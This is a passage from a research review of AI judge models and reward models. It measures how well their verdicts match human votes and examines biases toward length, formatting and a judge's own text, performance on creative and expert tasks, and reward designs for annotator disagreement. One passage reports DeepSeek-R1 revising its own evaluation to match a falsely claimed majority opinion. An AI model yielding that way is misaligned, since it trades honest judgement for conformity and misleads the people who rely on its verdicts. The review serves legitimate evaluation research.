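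The 8-billion-parameter model's two gains were similar, at 4.5 and 3.9 points. It started close to chance on both halves, so it could improve by learning basic skills that the large model already had, such as comparing each answer with the request. After training, it was still 5.6 points behind the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on human votes.

#### Synthetic training labels

None of J1's training labels came from people, and training on its pairs rewarded it for finding errors, the same skill the answer checks measure. Human preference data can help, as it did in Sun and colleagues' S2J experiments.

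But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the R1-distilled models show the same pattern and weren't trained on J1's pairs. Distillation improved their scores more on answer checks than on human votes, by 5.4 points versus 0.2 at 70 billion parameters and 3.7 versus 3.0 at 8 billion. DeepSeek's generative judge also did worse on human votes than its scalar model, though the two shared much of their training data.

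#### Noise in the votes

Some votes are careless or mistaken. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, reports its own review of 133 votes, which found 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but ambiguous, and 9.0% wrong. If the ambiguous votes could equally have gone the other way, a perfect judge would match about 82% of all the votes. PPE has only one vote for each pair, so nobody can calculate how often people agree with each other on its items.

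Noise also makes improvements look smaller. If a share ε of votes is reversed at random, a judge that picks the truly preferred answer with probability a matches the votes at a rate of

$$a(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,a$$

so every gain shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. The best possible score is 1 − ε. In Wang and colleagues' table of PPE results, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scores 70.6 on the human votes. The share of reversed votes therefore can't be much above 29%, and the factor can't be much below 0.41. If J1 had become 7.2 points better at predicting what people really prefer, at least 3 points should have remained visible. Noise may hide part of an improvement, but it can't reduce 7.2 points to 0.4.

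#### Preferences that reasoning does not settle

When both answers are correct and follow the request, a person's choice may depend on tone, length or layout, and more careful checking won't reveal which answer they prefer. This would explain why J1's training, EvalPlanner's training and distillation from R1 each improved the large model on answer checks but changed its score on human votes by at most half a point.

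Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges by length. It matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, more than a scalar reward model with 340 billion parameters did, but averaged only 46% on the answer checks. So a crude rule about style can predict votes fairly well and still be useless for finding errors.

This explanation and the synthetic labels probably work together, since a judge can learn people's tastes only from data that reflect them. The J1 experiments don't include a direct test, which would require retraining J1 on human votes with the same model and algorithm.

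### Current judges on human labels

Several studies from 2026 reported kappas both for agreement between humans and for the judge's agreement with humans, on the same kind of material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked annotators whether a chatbot's response showed an undesirable behaviour. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared a judge with experts on automatically written academic surveys. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts to check judges that evaluate laws proposed by models.

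| Source | What the raters judged | Between people | Judge and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Undesirable behaviour, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *DeepSurvey* | Survey articles | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Memorisation | 0.62–0.88 | 0.77 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Validity | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 |
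| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Structure | 0.74–0.90 | 0.84 |

On these fairly well-defined questions, the judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. The scientific-law figures compare the judge with the experts' combined label, which favours the judge. Its kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Agreement also depends on the choice of judge, and GPT-5.4 reached only 0.60 on the same items from *EUDAIMONIA*.

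Agreement can be even higher on narrow tasks. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. A vote among GPT-5.4 and two other judges matched it on 94.6%, because the other two were less accurate.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) shows why the judge with the highest kappa isn't always the best one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.726 with the majority verdict of legal experts, and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. But Gemini wrongly failed about three items for each one it wrongly passed, compared with 1.3 for GPT-5.4. An answer must pass every item in its rubric, so one wrongly failed item fails the whole answer. The benchmark therefore uses GPT-5.4 as its judge.

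Judges' agreement with humans is much lower when people simply say which answer they prefer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human choices between answers that contain advertising, with ties allowed. Eight untrained judges agreed with each other on about 70% of items, but their majority vote scored only about 48–50% against the human labels. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained on human preferences did better than the vote, which supports the view that judges need human data to learn such preferences.

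In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured an alpha of 0.28 between people on MultiPref. When they replaced one of the three human votes on each pair with a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the alpha rose to 0.33. Two of the three pairs of raters then include the judge, so this implies an alpha of very roughly 0.36 between Gemini and a person. The same calculation gives about 0.22 between GPT-5.6 Terra and a person. Current frontier models therefore seem to predict one person's preference about as well as another person would, though neither predicts it very well.

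Similarly, *ReFigBench* (2026), a paper on scientific figures rebuilt as editable slides, reports that its judge matched 72.4% of clear human choices, more often than two annotators agreed with each other.

The pattern in J1's results therefore still broadly holds, with judges doing well on questions with checkable answers and poorly on preference. But agreement between people doesn't fully predict which tasks suit a judge. On a dataset about loneliness, Omar and colleagues found an alpha of 0.90 between people, which fell to 0.61 or less when a model's rating replaced one person's. These studies don't repeat J1's before-and-after comparison on both kinds of label. The September 2026 table by Wang and colleagues covers both halves of PPE, but its only commercial judges are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 67.7 and 67.3 on human votes.

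### What is lost when a stronger model replaces people

Human labels are slow and expensive, so most of the main experiments used another model somewhere in their place.

| Experiment | Labels for training the judge | Who or what evaluated the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahan and colleagues' early judges | AI feedback | AI feedback and RewardBench |
| J1 | Distorted instructions and answer keys | Benchmarks, including human votes |
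| JudgeLRM | GPT-4's scores | GPT-4's labels and human labels |
| Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges | gpt-oss-120b's scores | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 |
| RLLM | gpt-oss-120b's verdicts | Answer keys and o3; GPT models for chat |
| CE-RM | Preference pairs and Qwen3-Max's examples | Benchmarks; language models for the policies |
| Zhang and colleagues' rubric formats | None | gpt-oss-120b |
| Xie and colleagues' probes | GPT-4o's verdicts | GPT-4o, with a small human check |
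| E-GenRM | Shoppers' behaviour | Benchmark and users of Taobao |

In the experiments that used a reference judge, a high score means agreement with that judge, so how much it implies about agreement with people depends on how often the reference judge itself agrees with them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reference judge matched 79% of LitBench labels, which come from people's votes on pairs of stories. If a smaller judge matched this reference 90% of the time, its agreement with people could be anywhere from 69% to 89%, depending on whether it disagreed with the reference where the reference was right or where it was wrong. If its disagreements were unrelated to whether the reference was right, the figure would be about 73%.

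Even the 79% applies only to the original stories. As the paper points out, it doesn't establish that people would agree with the reference judge on a trained policy's answers. Liu and colleagues' reference judge gave high scores to useless answers in that situation.

Models also tend to agree with each other more than with people. On SEAHORSE, Gehrmann asked several models whether a summary was supported by its article. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched the human labels only 70–74% of the time. An experiment that used one of these two models for training and the other for testing would show excellent accuracy, even though they share many errors.

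The choice of reference can also change the labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares three frontier models on 454 rubric criteria for answers to health questions. Pairs of models agreed on 84.4–90.8% of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority vote on 97.1%, but it was one of the three voters, so the paper warns against treating the vote as the truth.

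Collecting more verdicts from the same model doesn't remove its bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tests how many human votes or model verdicts are needed to identify the system that people prefer, using 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap in human votes. For human votes, 100 were always enough, though eight pairs needed at least 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, because their verdicts vary less than individual human votes. But Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Luna failed to identify the preferred system on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. Here a cheap model was a better substitute for human votes than more capable ones, but a developer could learn this only by collecting some human votes.

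A single model verdict also doesn't show how divided people are. A reference judge that prefers A gives the same label whether 95% or 55% of people would agree, so the trained judge earns the same reward for predicting that label in either case.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A kappa of 0.65 may be excellent for one task and poor for another, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare the judge with people on the same items. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test that leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator did, within a chosen margin. The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with crowd workers.

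Omar and colleagues' version, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's verdict replaces one randomly chosen label per item.
3. Calculate alpha for the human panel, R_h, and for the mixed panel, R_m.
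4. Repeat this 300 times. The judge passes if R_m + ε is greater than R_h in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

For panels of three, the margin is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

so the judge may increase disagreement by up to 10%. On MultiPref, R_h is 0.28 and the margin is 0.072. Llama-3.1-8B lowers alpha to 0.12, far outside the margin, so it fails. On the loneliness dataset, where people agree much more, the margin is only 0.01.

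In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Results were similar on a dataset of images with known labels. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, or 47%, though trying several prompts on the same items also gives a weak judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model failed on a dataset about persuasion.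 About 100 items were often enough for the test, so it is practical for a developer who can collect three labels per item.

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a judge can pass when the labels contain almost no information. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets for generated images, videos or speech fall below that level. The test also can't detect errors that people and the judge share.

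Passing the test supports replacing one annotator in a panel of three, with two people still contributing to each label, but a judge used as a reward model replaces the whole panel. The test also covers only the sampled answers, so a developer would have to collect new human labels and repeat the test as the policy's answers change.

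## Which cases divide judges from people

A judge can agree with people as often as another annotator would and still consistently disagree with them about one kind of answer. When they disagree, either the judge or the human label may be wrong. On some prompts, people are so divided that no single verdict could represent them.

### Length, formatting and tone

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five prompted judges on pairs of answers with the same content, where the fair verdict was a tie. In some pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and the other used plain prose. In others, one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

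| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The length scores come from 50 pairs, so Claude's and GPT-4o's could be due to chance. Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs to test whether markdown simply reads better. They chose markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the judges near 97% clearly differ from people, but the one at 73% may not.

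People share much of judges' preference for longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured this preference at 17.3% in judges and 12.9% in human raters. A judge with no length preference would therefore match these raters less closely on this measure than the biased judges did.

Newer judges may have the opposite fault, a bias against longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026. When they padded the better of two answers, all five newer judges switched to the shorter one clearly more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have switched too.

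Neither study varied how confident an answer sounds. The closest tests added emotional language or invented citations, and both affected the 2026 judges when added to the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues give more detailed figures for typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that outputs a probability for each option without writing text. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. An invented citation in the better answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and one in the worse answer raised it to 81%. These judges marked down answers with invented citations, which may be sensible, since some of the citations were implausible. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. They changed the verdicts of almost every language model, which suggests a problem with the texts as well as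 the judges.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges when the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. The reasoning models resisted this claim better on factual questions, but the two groups did about equally well on preference data. DeepSeek-R1 often began with its own evaluation, then revised it to match the supposed majority opinion.

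None of these judges had been trained to judge with reinforcement learning; they were only prompted to. The closest before-and-after evidence is J1's gain on RM-Bench, though the R1-distilled model gained almost as much without being trained to judge. RM-Bench tests whether a judge ignores style, not whether it weighs style as people do.

### Text like the judge's own

A judge that gives its own answers higher scores may be biased, or it may write better answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten models gave to their own text and to other models'. GPT-5.5 gave itself 5.78 and others 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave itself 3.68 and others 4.35. Three models scored themselves significantly higher and two significantly lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences,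 but that labels presenting a text as the judge's own or another model's did bias the scores.

Difficult questions can also make a judge seem to prefer its own answers, because a model that can't solve a problem will probably write a wrong answer and then fail to recognise it as wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one with how often, on the same questions, it prefers a wrong answer by a model of similar ability. If those rates were, say, 40% and 37%, only the difference of 3 percentage points would count as self-preference.

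This control requires knowing which answer is worse. For open-ended prompts, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the combined verdict of a panel of three other models, which it checked against human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger Llama won 66% of pairs according to the panel and 63% according to people, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. That is a kappa of about 0.43, which is modest for verdicts treated as correct. The control would also miss a style that all the models like and people don't.

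None of these experiments measures self-preference before and after reinforcement learning. When a judge scores answers to train a copy of itself, GRPO cancels the bias if the judge overrates all the answers equally, but if some answers are closer to the judge's usual style, training will favour those. A judge trained on a stronger model's scores could learn that model's preference for its own style, just as it could learn any other preference.

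### Stories and jokes

In creative writing, judges can't rely on finding errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, excluding texts with factual mistakes, bad grammar or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

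The table gives accuracy for all three judges trained with reinforcement learning and a selection of the others.

| Model | Kind | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5 7B | Trained reasoning judge | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1, from R1-distilled Qwen 14B | Trained reasoning judge | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, from R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Trained reasoning judge | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
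| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Average of 14 models | Prompted judges | 55.5 | 52.0 |

Ying and colleagues report in their abstract that generative reward models achieve 81.8%, but that is the best English score of a single model. The three RM-R1 judges average about 65% across both languages, and the 7-billion-parameter version built on an R1-distilled model did worse than a scalar model of the same size. The benchmark also doesn't include the models the RM-R1 judges were trained from, so it shows that a judge trained with reinforcement learning can do well on creative writing, but not that the training caused it.

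Length may also have helped some models. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the pairs weren't closely matched in length. General reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with the prompted judges' accuracy. o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, well below chance, so it tended to prefer the writing that the annotators had scored lower.

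Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judges on human choices. They paired stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, matched the votes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. After training on 43,827 other pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives each story a score reached 78%, and so did a judge that output only the letter of the better story. A judge that also learned to reason first, by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, reached 72%.

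In LitBench, Fein and colleagues conclude that written reasoning adds noise when a judge evaluates stories. The noise could instead come from training the judge to imitate another model's reasoning, which also led to poor results in Mahan and colleagues' experiments. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a trained judge that writes criteria for each request before comparing two texts, against 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best scalar models. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to make judgements of creative writing worse. Training LitBench's judge with GRPO on the same pairs, with and without reasoning, would show whether reasoning itself adds noise when judging its stories.

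*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the widest gap between a judge and readers. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by a non-reasoning model from the same company. The judge combined several prompted models and chose the story with the higher average score.

| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices of the reasoning model |
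| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o (40 pairs) | 61% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (20 pairs) | 43% | 95% |
| All | 55% | 98% |

The last row is weaker evidence of a fault in the judge than it looks, because if 55% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would have chosen that story every time. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence, because readers leaned towards V3 while the judge almost always chose R1. The judge agreed with the readers' overall preference on only 30% of those pairs.

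The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which might explain part of its preference for GPT-5. But R1's sentences are about as long as V3's, so something else must explain its verdicts on those two models.

For humour, the main source of human labels is the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which the public rates captions for a cartoon. GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025). *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) trained a model on a small amount of human data and compared it with five humour experts on 100 pairs from 50 contests. The model did slightly worse than the best expert, Bob Mankoff, who founded the contest and used to be the magazine's cartoon editor. The pairs were fairly easy, because the captions in each were ranked either 1st and 1,000th or 30th and 300th.

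*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) applies GRPO to the same problem. The model earns a reward for choosing the caption the crowd preferred, and further rewards when other judges approve of its reasoning about the picture and its style. Those judges don't see the correct caption, so they can't reward an explanation just for reaching the right choice.

### Medicine, law and other expert fields

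A patient may like a reassuring answer about chest pain that a doctor would reject because it doesn't mention calling an ambulance. A judge model can't agree with both, so its measured agreement with people in an expert field depends on who supplied the labels.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared a prompted judge with specialists in dietetics and mental health. On accuracy, the judge agreed more with the mental-health specialists than with the dietetics specialists. Telling the judge to act as an expert slightly improved average agreement in both fields, but it markedly reduced agreement on clarity in mental health. The expert persona may have led the judge to rate how clear the text would be to a specialist. The models are old, but the result is a reason to test such prompts separately for each criterion.

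Fixed rubrics leave less room for such differences, which may be why the judges on *Legal Research Bench* agreed well with legal experts.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares raters more broadly. It uses 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including law, academic research and fiction, and judgements that people had already made for their own purposes. These judgements came from gatekeepers such as patent examiners, from editors and prize juries, and from public votes. Written criteria predicted the choices of editors and juries best and public votes worst. A rubric that works well for one group may therefore miss more of what another group wants, even in the same field.

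All the judges compared with specialists here were prompted models. Reinforcement learning improved J1 at checking answers, so it might narrow the gap where experts rely on facts that a judge can check. To measure whether it also narrows the gap on the rest of an expert's judgement, researchers would have to compare the same judge with the same experts before and after training.

### Languages and cultures

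Judges are likely to be weakest in low-resource languages, and researchers know least about how they perform there. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of published work, found that researchers increasingly use judges for these languages but still validate them mostly on English.

On Ying and colleagues' creative-writing benchmark, the 14 prompted judges averaged 3.5 points lower in Chinese than in English. Of the RM-R1 judges, the best scored 8.5 points lower in Chinese, while the 14-billion-parameter one scored no lower. The two languages had different annotators, and the researchers adapted the Chinese prompts to Chinese genres and conventions, so the raters or the tasks could explain the gap. Chinese also has plenty of training text, so these results are weak evidence of how judges would perform in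 languages with less, such as Yoruba or Khmer.

The multi-task judge in *MENLO* is the closest test of reinforcement learning across languages. Its overall results are strong, but it could have improved more in languages it already handled well, which would widen the gap between languages. A developer would need the scores for each language before and after training to rule this out.

### Prompts on which people divide

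The seven readers in the short-story study agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (average alpha 0.07). One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. They weren't answering carelessly, since all seven made the same choice on three pairs, and most were consistent about which qualities decided their overall preference. Some cared more about engagement, for example, while others weighed several qualities about equally.

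The usual reward for judges trains them to ignore such divisions. Let h be the share of people who prefer answer A, and q the probability that the judge picks A. If each training label is one randomly chosen person's vote, the expected correctness reward is

$$E[R] = qh + (1-q)(1-h)$$

If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that picks A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, and one that always picks A gets 0.60. The reward is highest when the judge always sides with the majority, however small that majority is.

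Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict these splits by asking them what share of people would choose each label in five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with verifiable rewards, and smaller models distilled from it. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models made better predictions in only 18% of the matched comparisons.

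The table gives results for the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2, averaged over five model sizes. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual share, in percentage points. The correlation, computed on a random sample, measures whether the model predicts more disagreement where people disagreed more.

| Model | Error on divided items | Correlation with disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
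| Chat models, direct answer | 27.2 | 0.14 |
| Chat models, asked to reason | 20.2 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning models | 24.0 | 0.14 |
| ModernBERT, trained on human labels | 9.4 | 0.00 |

Any model that predicts splits near 50–50 will have a low error on the divided items, because the researchers selected items on which the minority was between a third and a half. A model that answered "50%" every time would be wrong by at most 16.7 points, which is lower than every language-model average in the table. ModernBERT, a small text classifier, has the lowest error but cannot tell which HelpSteer2 items people would disagree about.

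The comparison still suggests that training on problems with one right answer makes models overconfident about what people will choose. Ni and colleagues read some of the outputs on hate speech and emotions, and found that the reasoning models mostly predicted as if everyone would apply the written guidelines the same way, while the chat models took account of people's different backgrounds. Asking chat models to reason improved their predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Most of the reasoning models were trained to imitate R1, and none was trained as a judge, so the evidence about judge training is indirect. Like the formula, it suggests that the gap between judges and people is wider on prompts that divide people.

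### When the human label is the weaker guide

In some disagreements the raters are wrong, as with the mistaken votes in *SciArena*. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as judges. Flattery could also mislead raters, though none of the experiments here measures it. If a rater misses a factual error and picks the wrong answer, training rewards a judge for making the same mistake instead of for noticing the error.

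Votes can also reflect a story's age rather than its quality, because older Reddit stories have had more time to collect upvotes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Without this rule, a small reward model's accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs.

Correcting for length is harder to justify. Readers preferred the longer story in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the votes. A model trained without this step levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. But readers may enjoy longer stories, or better writers may write more, so the correction can remove a real preference along with the bias. The researchers corrected the test set in the same way, which partly explains why models trained on corrected data did better on it.

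When a judge disagrees with the human vote about a factual error, the judge may be right, and a developer can check the verdict against evidence. Disagreements about tone or humour need a different remedy, because no outside evidence can prove the reader wrong.

### Remedies that use human data

The simplest use of human data is to choose the judge's prompt. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias on 400 human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench. In the best one, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the result was a tie if its two verdicts differed. This method raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the tie rule, since the human labels include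 ties.

Calibration on human ratings can fail when the texts change. The judge in the short-story study used examples from 97 older stories with human ratings, and the researchers picked the best model for each quality. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with the older ratings, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier judge without examples. The 0.64 is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the models on the same stories. The older set also included many weak stories, which made differences in quality easier to see. On the new stories, the calibrated judge made the one-sided choices described above.

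Training on many human choices brought a clearer gain in LitBench, 5 points over the best prompted judge. Fein and colleagues also had their scalar model rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories it ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers' preferences generally matched the model's. This was an easy test, because a judge used to train a policy must separate stories much closer in quality.

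Written criteria help only as far as people can explain what they like. Spangher and colleagues measured this limit by training three kinds of model to predict the same human judgements. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added written criteria applied by a language model, and the third added the full text. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the second kind captured at least 85% of the preference that the third could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, it captured 61–85%.

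Some of the missing preference might come from criteria that nobody had thought of. The researchers therefore estimated how much further searching could add:

$$\text{missing value} \;\le\; G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + s\,v_{\text{cap}}$$

G is the improvement from the latest round of searching, and μ is the chance that the next proposed criterion is new. The last term allows for s rare criteria worth up to v_cap each. If the latest round added 0.4 points and one proposal in five was new, the main term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 points, so more searching would add little.

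Language models proposed these criteria from labelled examples, and experts might write better ones. Still, the result is a reason for caution about judges that write a rubric before each verdict. Spangher and colleagues also found that when a preference model gave written criteria more weight, it lost more of the preferences that the criteria didn't cover. In the short-story study, readers given the same five definitions of quality still disagreed because they weighted them differently.

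When people disagree about a prompt, the judge can predict the split instead of a winner. Wang and colleagues' *Diffusion Reward Models* produces a range of possible scores for an answer. On data with repeated human ratings, these scores formed separate clusters more often where people disagreed more. This shows that the model detects some disagreement, but not that it can identify which people hold which view.

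A judge trained with reinforcement learning could learn the split from ordinary single votes if the reward changed. Suppose the judge states a probability p̂ that a person will prefer A, and the label l is 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. The reward

$$R = 1 - (\hat{p} - l)^2$$

is highest on average when p̂ equals the true share. If 60% of people prefer A, a prediction of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while a prediction of 1 earns 0.60. J1 and RM-R1 use the correctness reward, so their results can't show how well this would work.

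Predicting a particular group's view would also require knowing who gave each label and having enough raters from that group. Seven students from one university are too few to represent readers in general, let alone several groups of readers.

Stated probabilities can also help a developer decide which cases to send to people. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone and invented citations in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so people who checked only uncertain cases would miss many of those errors.
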